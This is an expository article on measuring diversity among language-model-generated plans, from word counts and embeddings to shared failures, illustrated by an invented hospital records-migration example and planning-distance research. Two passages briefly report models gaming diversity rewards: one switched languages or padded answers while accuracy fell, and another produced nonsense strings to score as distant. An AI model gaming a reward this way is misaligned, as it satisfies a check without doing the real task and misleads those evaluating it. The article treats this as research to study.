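# Measuring diversity among generated plans: wording, meaning, decisions and failures

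## How plans can differ, and why it matters whether they fail together

Plan diversity is the degree to which candidate plans for the same task differ from one another. It has become more important in practice because language models, AI systems that generate text in response to a prompt, can easily write many plans for a task. People who build on these models often ask for several plans in case one rests on a mistake that another avoids. Whether this helps depends on how the plans differ. Two plans can share hardly any words and still fail in the same circumstances. Tieman and Markou (2026) argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that an additional model provides no real backup if it repeats the first model's errors.

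A proposer is a model, or a model with a given prompt, that produces a candidate plan. The candidates for one task make up a plan set. An evaluator, which may be a person, another model or an automatic test, chooses a plan from the set, and an executor carries it out. Eric Drexler described a similar arrangement in the open agency model, an alternative to a single AI agent that both plans and acts. In his version, generative models produce diverse proposals, diverse critics help to select among them, and other agents implement the result within budgets and schedules. Drexler's model defines the roles but not the systems that fill them. One large AI model could in principle fill all three, so separating the roles does not guarantee that their mistakes will be separate.

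### Four levels of difference

Plans differ most visibly in their wording. Lexical diversity is the extent to which they use different words and word sequences. A common measure is distinct-n, the proportion of a set's n-word sequences that are not repeats. It takes little compute, but it is easy to raise without making the plans differ in a useful way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded during training for distinct four-word sequences as well as for quality. On mathematics questions, the model often earned the reward by writing in a different language or adding remarks on how hard the problem was, and its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without a diversity reward.

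Semantic diversity is how much plans differ in meaning. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring the distance between the plans' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together.

Decision-level diversity is the extent to which plans commit to different actions, methods or assumptions. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) define a similar concept, "functional diversity", in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. Two responses are functionally diverse if a user would perceive them as meaningfully different for the task, which for problem-solving and design tasks means that they use different solution strategies. But the differences a user perceives between plans may not match what happens when someone acts on them.

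The remaining level is failure. A failure vector records the test conditions under which a plan, program or model fails. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) call the same object a "failure set", meaning all the demands, or input situations, that a program cannot handle correctly. Adding up the probabilities of those demands gives the program's probability of failure. Measures computed from failure vectors are outcome-based, because they use the results of executing the plans or grading the answers, not the text of the plans.

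Software engineers drew similar distinctions well before language models existed. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) wrote for the British nuclear industry about protection systems in which two differently written programs monitor the same plant. They distinguished diversity of process (separate teams, different programming languages), of product (programs with different structures), of faults (programs with different defects) and of failures (programs that fail on different demands). In their view, only diversity of failures matters in practice, and the other kinds are means to it, possibly not even necessary ones. For AI plans, using different models and prompts is diversity of process, while differences in wording, meaning and decisions are diversity of product.

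### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new computer system, and four proposers return the following plans. The example is invented, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

- Plan A: "copy the records on saturday check the totals then switch to the new system"
- Plan B: "duplicate every file at the weekend verify all counts and move users across afterwards"
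- Plan C: "copy the records on saturday check the totals then keep to the old system"
- Plan D: "move one ward each night and compare its totals with the copied records"

A plan fails if staff end up without correct and usable records. Exactly one of ten equally likely conditions will hold. Each plan's column in the table is its failure vector.

| Condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
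| 1. Corrupted entries leave the totals unchanged | fails | fails | works | fails |
| 2. The new system misreads dates | fails | fails | works | fails |
| 3. Bulk copying overloads the old system | fails | fails | fails | works |
| 4. Staff must use two systems at once, and make errors | works | works | works | fails |
| 5. The old system later breaks down | works | works | fails | works |
| 6. The old system later loses its support | works | works | fails | works |
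| 7 to 10. Nothing goes wrong | works | works | works | works |

Every plan fails in three out of ten conditions, so no plan is better than another on its own. Pairs of plans differ in their joint failure rate, which is the share of conditions in which both plans fail. This rate is 0.3 for A with B, 0.2 for A with D and 0.1 for A with C.

Plans A and B share only the word "the", but they are the same plan: copy everything over the weekend, count, then switch. Plans A and C have the same word in twelve of their fourteen positions, but the two words that differ reverse the choice of which system the hospital will depend on afterwards, and most of the risk comes from that choice. By shared words, A and C are the most similar pair, followed by A and D, then A and B. The joint failure rates run in the opposite order, with A and B failing together most often.

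Plan D differs from plan A in wording and meaning, and it also changes the method by moving one ward at a time. This avoids a bulk copy from the old system but creates a new problem for staff. Plan D still assumes that matching totals mean correct records and that the new system reads them properly, the two assumptions that make plan A fail in conditions 1 and 2. Different decisions make plans less likely to fail together only when they affect the cause of the failure.

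### The two-by-two table and the independence baseline

Most outcome-based measures for a pair start from one small table. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, set it out for pairs of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It counts the cases that both members get right, the cases that only one gets right, and the cases that both get wrong. For plans A and C the counts are these:

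| | C works | C fails |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 5 | 2 |
| A fails | 2 | 1 |

The joint failure rate, which Kuncheva and Whitaker call the double-fault measure, is the bottom right cell divided by the total. The table for A and B has seven conditions in the top left cell, three in the bottom right and none elsewhere. The table for A and D has six in the top left, two in the bottom right and one in each of the other two cells. Other statistics, such as the Q-statistic, combine the four cells differently.

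Joint failure rates are usually compared with the rate expected under statistical independence. Littlewood and Strigini define two versions of a program as failing independently if the probability that both fail on a demand equals the product of their individual failure probabilities. For the hospital plans, that product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Plans A and B fail together more than three times as often as this, and A and D more than twice as often. Plans A and C are about as close to independent as ten equally likely conditions allow, since the rate can only change in steps of 0.1. Plans C and D never fail together, which is better than independence. Littlewood and colleagues describe this as the ideal for software too, with one version especially unlikely to fail in the situations where the other is especially likely to.

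Assuming that failures are independent can greatly change the estimated risk when there are many members. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each of which fails with probability 0.1, in a system that is unsafe only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1, so nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

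Independence is a reference point, but complete independence "rarely, if ever, occurs in practice", according to Littlewood and colleagues, who were writing about engineered components in general. Even without copying or shared training, failures can be dependent because tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds nine times in ten on half of its tasks and one time in ten on the other half. Its average success rate is 0.5, so if attempts were independent, two attempts would both fail on 25% of tasks. In fact both fail on 1% of the easy tasks and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for repeated attempts by one model, the chance of at least one success is never higher than independence would predict, and is lower whenever the attempts are correlated.

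### A sound plan, and an evaluator able to find it

In the reactor systems that Littlewood and Strigini studied, either program can shut the plant down by itself, so shutdown fails only if both programs fail. But the hospital cannot both switch to the new system and keep to the old one. Somebody has to choose one plan, usually before it is clear which condition holds.

An evaluator that picks blindly has a failure rate of 0.3 with any of these sets, however diverse, because each plan fails at that rate. A perfect evaluator, one that knows the condition in advance, fails only when every plan in the set does. The share of conditions in which that happens, called the all-fail rate, is 0.3 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and zero for all four plans together. Real evaluators fall somewhere between. Suppose the hospital first imports a small sample of records as a trial that would expose only misread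 dates. With A and C, the evaluator can choose C if the dates are misread and A otherwise, which lowers the failure rate to 0.2. With A and B, or with A and D, the trial exposes the same problem but doesn't help the evaluator choose, because both plans fail when dates are misread.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) call the two requirements coverage and identifiability. Coverage means that the set contains a useful candidate, and identifiability means that the available evidence distinguishes that candidate from the rest. The researchers measured both on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks and uses hidden tests to decide whether a repair works. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. Eight attempts included at least one correct repair on 79.0% of them. A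 selector that used model-written criticisms and pairwise comparisons, without access to the hidden tests, chose a correct repair on 76.4%. The difference between the last two figures, 2.6 percentage points, is the generation-verification gap as defined in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025).

Either requirement can limit the solve rate. On the tasks that this system still missed, 89% of the sets contained no correct repair, so better judging could not have helped. Going from eight to sixteen attempts by the same model raised the share of tasks with a correct candidate only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that if a proposer has no chance of producing a sound candidate on some tasks, repetition cannot lower its failure rate below a certain floor. A plateau at sixteen attempts does not establish where that floor lies, however. In another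 experiment, they kept the candidates fixed, with a correct one available on 79.2% of tasks, and gave the comparing model access to the code repository. The solve rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, which still left most of the available gain unused. In some other cases, selecting with a badly aligned comparator was worse than not selecting at all.

Open-ended plans are probably harder to judge than repairs. Bay and Yearick point out that sound verifiers exist in only a few domains, such as proofs that a proof assistant can check, and that elsewhere a system has to select by frequency or by a learned score. Selecting by frequency works poorly when proposers make the same mistakes. Three of the four hospital plans move users to the new system on the basis of matching totals, and an evaluator might well take that agreement as evidence that the plans are sound. In conditions 1 and 2, all three fail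 and only plan C, which differs from them, is sound.

### Comparing members of equal quality

The hospital plans are easy to compare because they all fail at the same rate. Real proposers rarely do, and this distorts the raw joint failure rates. Two proposers that each fail half the time will fail together in 25% of conditions by chance alone, while two that each fail a tenth of the time will do so in 1%. A high joint failure rate may therefore reflect a shared flaw or just low accuracy. Similarly, if weaker models happened to write more varied text, varied wording would appear to go with joint failure even if it had no bearing on which errors the models share. A capability control adjusts for differences in accuracy statistically, by comparing pairs or sets that are equally accurate.

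A measure of diversity should therefore be judged by whether it predicts joint failure among plans of equal quality. Word overlap fails this test completely in the hospital example, but the example was designed to produce that result and shows only that plans can differ at one level without differing at another. Evidence of how often this happens in practice is hard to get for open-ended plans. A hospital moves its records once, under whichever condition happens to hold, and never learns how the rejected plans would have fared. Most existing tests concern programs and benchmark answers, because programs can be run on thousands of inputs and answers can be checked against a key.

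## Word counts and embeddings tested against human judgement

A short program can score any set of plans for differences in wording or meaning, without executing the plans or consulting an answer key. This explains much of the popularity of text-based measures. The meaning of the scores is less certain, and researchers have mostly investigated it by checking whether people who read the texts also find them different.

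### Measures of wording

Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of n-word sequences, so a score of 1 means no sequence is repeated. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, while working on chatbots that answered too many messages with stock phrases such as "I don't know". They divided by the total number of words instead of sequences, which changes the score slightly because a 14-word text has only 13 two-word sequences. They also noticed that lexical diversity can rise without semantic diversity, a weakness that later tests confirmed. This happened when they added an existing technique for making candidate replies differ from one another. For example, "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" use different words but have the same meaning.

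Both versions depend on the length of the texts, because each further word adds to the total but is less likely to be new as the text grows. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, calculated the effect for the simplest case, where every word in a vocabulary of size V is equally likely. The expected number of different words in a text of C words is then V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]. With their vocabulary of 30,522 words, this gives an expected distinct-1 of about 0.98 for 1,000 words of text and 0.29 for 100,000. A proposer that writes long plans would therefore look less diverse than one that writes short plans, even if both chose words in the same way.

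Liu and colleagues suggest dividing by this expected number instead of the raw total. They asked crowd workers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems, then compared the workers' ranking of the systems with each measure's ranking. They used the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correction raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. With only ten systems, neither gain is firmly established. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes a remedy that works with any diversity measure. It places each text's score in one of ten bands among texts of the same length.

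Self-BLEU, from *Texygen* (2018), adapts BLEU, a machine-translation score that compares a translation with reference translations. BLEU rises with the share of a text's word sequences that also occur in the references. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set using the remaining texts as references, then averages the results, so a high score means low diversity. Like distinct-n, it depends only on the words.

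### Measures of meaning

Measures of semantic diversity usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance between them is usually one minus that similarity, and mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs in the set.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) takes a different approach, borrowed from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. For n texts, the calculation begins with an n-by-n matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, like the shares of species in a habitat. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

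Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi Score of n texts is 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by n are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1.22, little more than a single text.

The Vendi score can separate sets that have the same mean pairwise distance. Suppose one set of four plans consists of two unrelated plans, each present twice, and in another set of four, every pair of plans has a similarity of one third. The mean pairwise distance is 0.67 in both, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first set, matching its two distinct plans, and about 3.5 for the second. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order, and lower orders give rare items more weight.

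Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 measures of this kind. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21, did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against it. The average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy, which is computed from a network linking the embeddings. The embedding model also mattered. Mean pairwise distance was a weak guide to the number of topics with one model and a reasonable guide with another. It is unclear whether these rankings hold for plans, because a plan set contains a handful of long texts and they tested only large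 sets of single sentences.

### Scores for the hospital plans

In the invented hospital example, plans A and B paraphrase each other, A and C differ in two words that reverse the main decision, and D moves one ward at a time. Distinct-2 in this table is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| Pair | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Joint failure rate |
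|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 25/28 = 0.89 | 26/26 = 1.0 | 0.3 |
| A with D | 22/27 = 0.81 | 25/25 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A with C | 14/28 = 0.50 | 17/26 = 0.65 | 0.1 |

Someone who used distinct-2 to pick a pair would reject A and C, the pair that fails together least often. Distinct-2 also gives A and B the same score as A and D, while distinct-1 and a count of shared words both wrongly rank A and B above A and D.

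An embedding would probably place A close to B, but it may also place A close to C. This is an untested expectation. A and C share a subject, a sequence of steps and nearly all their words. An embedding condenses all of that into one list of numbers, in which the reversed decision may make little difference.

The closest measured parallel comes from mathematics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, collected 80 pairs of correct model-written solutions to 20 problems. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same approach. Each pair received two judgements, which agreed for 80% of pairs. Neither two-word sequences nor embedding distance reliably matched these judgements. In one case, two solutions that both used the discriminant of a quadratic equation, but with different algebra, were scored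 as further apart than two that used different methods in similar notation.

Lee and colleagues traced the errors to two causes, both of which would affect plans. First, solutions to the same problem share a lot of material, such as restated conditions and routine steps, whatever their approach. Both measures were markedly worse at telling approaches apart on the half of the problems with a word overlap above 61%. The second cause was paraphrase, since small changes in wording or notation were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. It may therefore be too optimistic to expect an embedding to recognise even A and B as one plan.

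Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs, then used it to group solutions by approach for a larger test. Existing measures usually gave a higher score to a set with two approaches than to a set with one. They did much worse at comparing two approaches with three, or three with four. People who assemble plan sets are likely to face these harder comparisons, because a set in which every plan is the same is easy to spot.

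Rewarding embedding distance during training did not reliably preserve different approaches either. In one model with seven billion parameters, the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 1.96 before training to 1.76 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and to 1.51 when training also rewarded distance. The reward helped slightly in a smaller model, where the number fell from 2.30 to 1.85 with it and to 1.79 without it.

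### Tevet and Berant's two tests

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) is the founding test of these measures. Texts have no true diversity score to check a measure against, so Tevet and Berant controlled diversity when the texts were written. A model or a person produced each set of responses under a setting that made the set more or less diverse, and they judged a measure by how well its scores correlated with that setting. The three tasks were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words.

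In the first test, a language model wrote the responses at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable words. In the second, crowd workers wrote the responses, and the content varied instead. Each worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then chose one and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. Both sets varied in wording, but only the five original responses varied in content. For example, one question asked what somebody had missed in the first 20 minutes. A set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a set of rephrasings included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

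The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the setting. Sentence-BERT is an embedding model, and its score is the mean pairwise similarity with the sign reversed. For the human scores, other crowd workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: completions | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: completions |
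|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human rating | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n was the best or joint best measure in the temperature test and the weakest of these three in the content test. A higher temperature directly produces more unusual word sequences, which distinct-n counts. At a temperature of 0.25, a model ended a story about a fire next door with "It was a fire" again and again. At 1.1, one of its endings was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was", which adds several new word sequences but little new meaning. In the content test, the workers had varied their wording in both kinds of set, so distinct-n was close to its maximum for both. With the best possible cut-off, it classified 67% to 77% of sets correctly, depending on the task, compared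 with 50% for guessing. Sentence-BERT reached 79% to 90% and the human ratings 81% to 95%.

Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form and not meaning, because human ratings correlated with it less strongly than distinct-n did. Their results support only a cautious version of this claim, since the human ratings still correlated with temperature at 0.69 or more.

The embedding scores also partly reflected differences in wording that happened to accompany differences in content. Tevet and Berant later collected about 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 so that distinct-n did not correlate with content. All the neural measures did substantially worse on this selection than on the full collection. For replies, the best neural measure scored 0.6 and human raters scored 0.7.

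Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used the collection to test a measure based on how much easier each response becomes for a language model to predict once the model has seen the others. They noticed that the rephrased sets tended to repeat dramatic endings, which are harder to predict than ordinary ones. This flaw in the collection distorts any measure that responds to how surprising a text is. On completions, their measure identified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT.

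### Using a model's ratings

Because human ratings are expensive, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) used ratings from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to examine 12 diversity measures in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. The task was to write plausible sentences from a few given words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". GPT-4o rated the diversity of sets of four sentences from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged five ratings per set and left out pairs of sets whose averages were less than half a point apart. Asking GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse had not worked, because it chose the second set 87% of the time even when the order was random.

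The link to human judgement is therefore indirect. Five trained annotators judged 70 pairs of sets and agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average. They agreed moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues then counted how often each measure picked the same set as GPT-4o. These are the percentages for sentences written by GPT-4-turbo:

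| Measure | All pairs | High-quality sets | Low-quality sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, three-word sequences | 48.4 | 73.5 | 27.6 |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| Mean pairwise similarity of embeddings | 76.9 | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| Vendi score on embeddings, order 0.5 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 81.1 |

Over all pairs, the embedding measures agreed with GPT-4o far more often than self-BLEU, which did no better than chance. But much of that gap came from the low-quality sets, which Zhang and colleagues had made by asking for nonsense or by shuffling words. Scrambled sentences share few word sequences, so self-BLEU rates them as diverse. Among fluent sets, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time, slightly more often than mean pairwise similarity did, and only the Vendi score was clearly better. When two other models generated the sentences, the Vendi score beat self-BLEU on fluent sets by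 about 4 percentage points for one model and 10 for the other. In a second task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, the Vendi score and self-BLEU both reached 77%.

Current models rarely write scrambled plans, so the figures for fluent sets are the better guide to plan sets. The Vendi score does better on fluent sets, though by much less than in the overall figures. The advantage of embeddings also varies with the type of task. Jain and colleagues found correlations with human annotations of 0.43 to 0.82 for embedding diversity and 0.25 to 0.70 for vocabulary diversity across task types.

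Most of the measures gave higher average diversity scores to nonsense than to sensible sentences. Mean pairwise similarity, for example, gave a score of 42.0 for nonsense and 26.8 for sensible sentences. People tend to err in the opposite direction. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people rated a varied set as less diverse if it was badly written, so in the main study they had workers judge quality first and then told them to ignore it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests the same bias as one possible reason human evaluators gave one method's stories a lower relative score for diversity than an automatic measure did. This bias could also make a set of one good plan and several poor alternatives look more uniform to a reader than it is.

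### More words without more meaning

If wording and meaning can vary independently in this way, attempts to make models more diverse may improve one without the other. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, looked for this in conversations of up to 1,000 rounds between three copies of a model, with no set topic. They counted the different words used so far, and embedded each block of ten rounds to measure how far a conversation had moved from its start and how far apart separate conversations were. The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations stayed close in meaning to where they had begun.

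They then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, longer outputs, more participants and a mixture of models from different developers. Most increased the number of different words, but none produced a statistically reliable increase in the distance a conversation travelled from its start. Temperature produced the sharpest contrast between vocabulary and distance. Raising it from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about 36 times and that of GPT-4-mini about 21 times, while the distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini. But at temperature 2 the models were writing fragments of several languages and computer code, so the result is weak evidence about the moderate temperatures that people use for planning.

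One intervention did increase the distance between conversations. Kong and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity, and it began to repeat nonsensical strings, different ones in each conversation, whose embeddings were far apart. They discovered this by reading the transcripts and did not count it as an improvement. Anyone who optimises a set of plans for embedding distance would also need to read the plans.

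The small number of runs limits the evidence that the other interventions do not work. Most conditions had three conversations per model, which gives only three pairs to compare. In a separate analysis, going from three to six conversations per model halved the average standard error of the distance between conversations, from 0.066 to 0.033. With so few runs, a moderate benefit could easily go undetected. No people rated the conversations. Kong and colleagues instead checked their distances against two other models' judgements of similarity in meaning, and found correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. The correlations are negative because greater distance should go with lower similarity.

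Proposers write plans for a definite task without seeing one another's work, so their situation differs from that of models that read their own conversation for hundreds of rounds. The main lesson that carries over is that a larger vocabulary is not evidence that a change of prompt or temperature has produced different plans.

### From content to failure

None of these studies recorded whether different texts failed in the same circumstances. Story endings and replies to comments can't fail the way plans can, and Lee and colleagues compared only correct solutions. The studies' results apply to plans only if plans with different content fail in different circumstances.

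Ratings of content are most useful for finding duplicates. If careful readers agree that two plans commit to the same steps and decisions, whatever makes one fail should normally make the other fail too, unless the people carrying them out interpret the wording differently. A reader would see at once that hospital plans A and B are the same plan. A measure that closely matches these ratings could remove duplicates from a set of plans before an evaluator reviews them.

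The reverse inference is much weaker. The same reader would rightly rate A and D as different, yet both rely on matching totals. The reader would have to know how records get corrupted and identify each plan's assumptions to foresee that this shared reliance can make them fail together. None of the rating tasks required readers to predict failures.

The size of a difference in content can also mislead. A and C have the same steps up to the last one, so a reader might well call A and D more different, but A and D fail together twice as often as A and C. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that responses can be diverse by their own measure and still "fail uniformly". To test for this, researchers need texts with known outcomes, such as the graded answers that Tieman and Markou use to compare models' writing with the errors they share.

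## Plan distances in automated planning

In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Planners output plans in a formal notation with fixed names for actions and objects, which removes differences of style. Researchers have still argued for decades about how to tell whether two plans are meaningfully different, and they have faced many of the same problems as the designers of text-based measures.

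A planning problem specifies the facts that hold at the start (the initial state), the available actions, and what must be true at the end (the goal). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is satisfied after the last action.

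*Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) proposed some of the first plan distances that work on any planning problem. One reason for proposing them was that a program that combines web services might need an alternative when one combination breaks down, and that alternative should be "less likely to be failing simultaneously".

### Actions, states and causal links

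The action distance treats each plan as a set of actions. For plans P and Q, a common version is:

action distance = 1 − |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

The action distance is the share of all the actions in two plans that only one of them contains. Srivastava and colleagues instead divide the number of unshared actions by the combined length of the plans, which changes the values but not the ranking of pairs. The state distance makes the same comparison using the states the plans pass through, and the causal-link distance makes it using their causal links. A causal link connects an action that produces a fact to a later action that needs that fact.

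Srivastava and colleagues use three small plans to show that these distances can give conflicting results. The goal has three parts. Plan 1 carries out actions A1, A2 and A3 at the same time, one for each part. Plan 2 carries out the same actions one after another. Plan 3 also begins with A1 but replaces A2 and A3 with two other actions, each of which needs the result of the action before it.

| Plans | Actions | States | Causal links |
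|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | same | different | same |
| 2 and 3 | different | same | different |
| 1 and 3 | different | different | different |

The most useful comparison depends on what goes wrong. If A2 became impossible, plans 1 and 2 would fail and plan 3 would succeed, even though the state distance between plans 2 and 3 is zero. If A1 became impossible, all three would fail.

The invented hospital plans can be written in the same form. Plan A has three actions: copy all the records, check the totals, and switch staff to the new system. Plan B has the same three if "duplicate" and "copy" are counted as one action. Plan C replaces only the switch, and plan D replaces only the bulk copy. Suppose another proposer returns plan A with three useless additions: order stationery, book a meeting room, and water the plants.

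Plan A has four causal links. Copying supplies records to the check and to the switch, the check supplies the switch with confirmation that the records are sound, and the switch achieves the goal. The useless actions add no links because they have no preconditions and their effects are never used.

| Pair | Action distance | Causal-link distance | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
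| A with padded A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A with D | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| A with C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The action distance correctly treats A and B as the same plan, but it gives the same score to useless padding, a change of method and a reversal of the main decision. The causal-link distance ranks the pairs correctly. A and D still share the link from the check to the switch, which is the link that breaks when matching totals hide bad records. But writing the plans down differently could change the ranking, and the distance counts every link equally, whether or not it is likely to break.

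Srivastava and colleagues tested their distances on six logistics problems. They measured how long a planner took to find sets of plans that were a required distance apart, and how those sets scored on the other two distances. Sets that met a requirement on action distance were on average 1.26 times as far apart in states and 1.98 times as far apart in causal links. Sets that met a requirement on states or causal links were less than half as far apart in actions. These results seem to favour the action distance, but the padded hospital plan is a counterexample, with an action distance of 0.5 and no difference in causal links.

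### Padding and the search for better measures

Planners often pad their plans with unnecessary actions. In *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014) ran several planners on five sets of problems from planning competitions, allowing up to ten hours per problem to produce as many as 1,000 plans. Nearly every planner returned plans with loops that did nothing for the goal, such as lifting a crate and dropping it again, and some plans had 10 to 30 extra actions. These loops raise the average action distance, which, because it is an average, can also hide many near copies in a set.

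Roberts and colleagues added three measures. Uniqueness counts the plans left after removing those that only reorder another plan's actions or add to them. The parsimony ratio divides the length of the shortest working plan that can be built from a plan's own actions by the length of the original, so a plan with no unnecessary actions scores 1. Overlap is the set of plans that two planners both found.

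The padded hospital plan fails the uniqueness test because it contains all of plan A. Its parsimony ratio is 3/6 = 0.5. Uniqueness is not enough by itself. If plan A were not in the set, two versions of it with different useless additions would both count as unique, because neither contains the other.

Roberts and colleagues' results on a set of problems about moving crates between depots show why they needed several measures. A planner that steered its search towards a high action distance returned 1,848 plans, of which 54 were unique. A successor to one of the planners from Srivastava and colleagues returned 18,038 plans, of which 17,991 were unique. But its average parsimony ratio was 0.53 for the plans on which the researchers could calculate it, so nearly half of a typical plan was unnecessary. In four of the five sets of problems, a random walk that ignored both diversity and quality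 produced more diverse plans than the planner that steered towards diversity.

Different planners usually had few or no plans in common. For language models, the equivalent measure would be how often two proposers suggest the same plan. Low overlap is weak evidence that they fail independently, because versions of one plan padded with unnecessary steps count as different plans.

### Different actions with the same effect

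Plans can also differ in necessary actions and still do the same thing. In *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) describe two 15-action plans for moving crates. One uses only the first of two trucks, and the other uses the second truck for the same journeys. Nine actions in each plan name the truck, so the plans share only 6 of their 24 distinct actions and have an action distance of 0.75.

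In another pair, both plans contain the same 15 actions, but one puts a crate in its final place midway and the other does so at the end. Their action distance is 0, although Abdelwahed and colleagues consider them different because they achieve parts of the goal in a different order. The uniqueness measure would discard one as a reordering of the other.

To capture such cases, Abdelwahed and colleagues compare the order and timing of subgoals, the separate parts of the goal. They mark each step that achieves a subgoal with that subgoal's letter and every other step with an X, then count the positions where two plans' sequences differ. For example, XAXXB and XBXXA differ in two of five positions, which gives a similarity of 0.6. On this measure, the two truck plans have a similarity of 1 and the plans with the same actions 0.67.

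The researchers judged these scores by their own intuition about which plans were alike, which concerns what the plans do when everything works. If the first truck breaks down, the plan with the second truck is a useful backup, but a measure that treats the two plans as identical would discard it. If a road on the route is closed, both plans fail. Whether the difference matters cannot be determined from the list of actions alone, because it depends on whether a truck breakdown or a road closure is more likely.

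### Landmarks and criteria that users choose

A landmark is a fact that every solution must make true at some point. Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, compares plans by how they satisfy disjunctive landmarks. A disjunctive landmark is a set of alternatives, at least one of which every solution must achieve. Every hospital plan, for example, must leave staff depending on either the new system or the old one, and only plan C leaves them depending on the old one. Adding useless actions to a plan does not change which alternative it satisfies.

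Bryce argues that differences in actions, states or causal links can mislead because plans with different structures may be equivalent in meaning. In experiments, the landmark distance was less open to padding. Plans far apart in landmarks were also far apart in actions, but the reverse often did not hold. This supports the landmark distance as the stricter measure, though the experiments compared it with another distance and not with failures. In the hospital example, the landmark distance would also miss the advantage of moving one ward at a time unless that choice had its own landmark.

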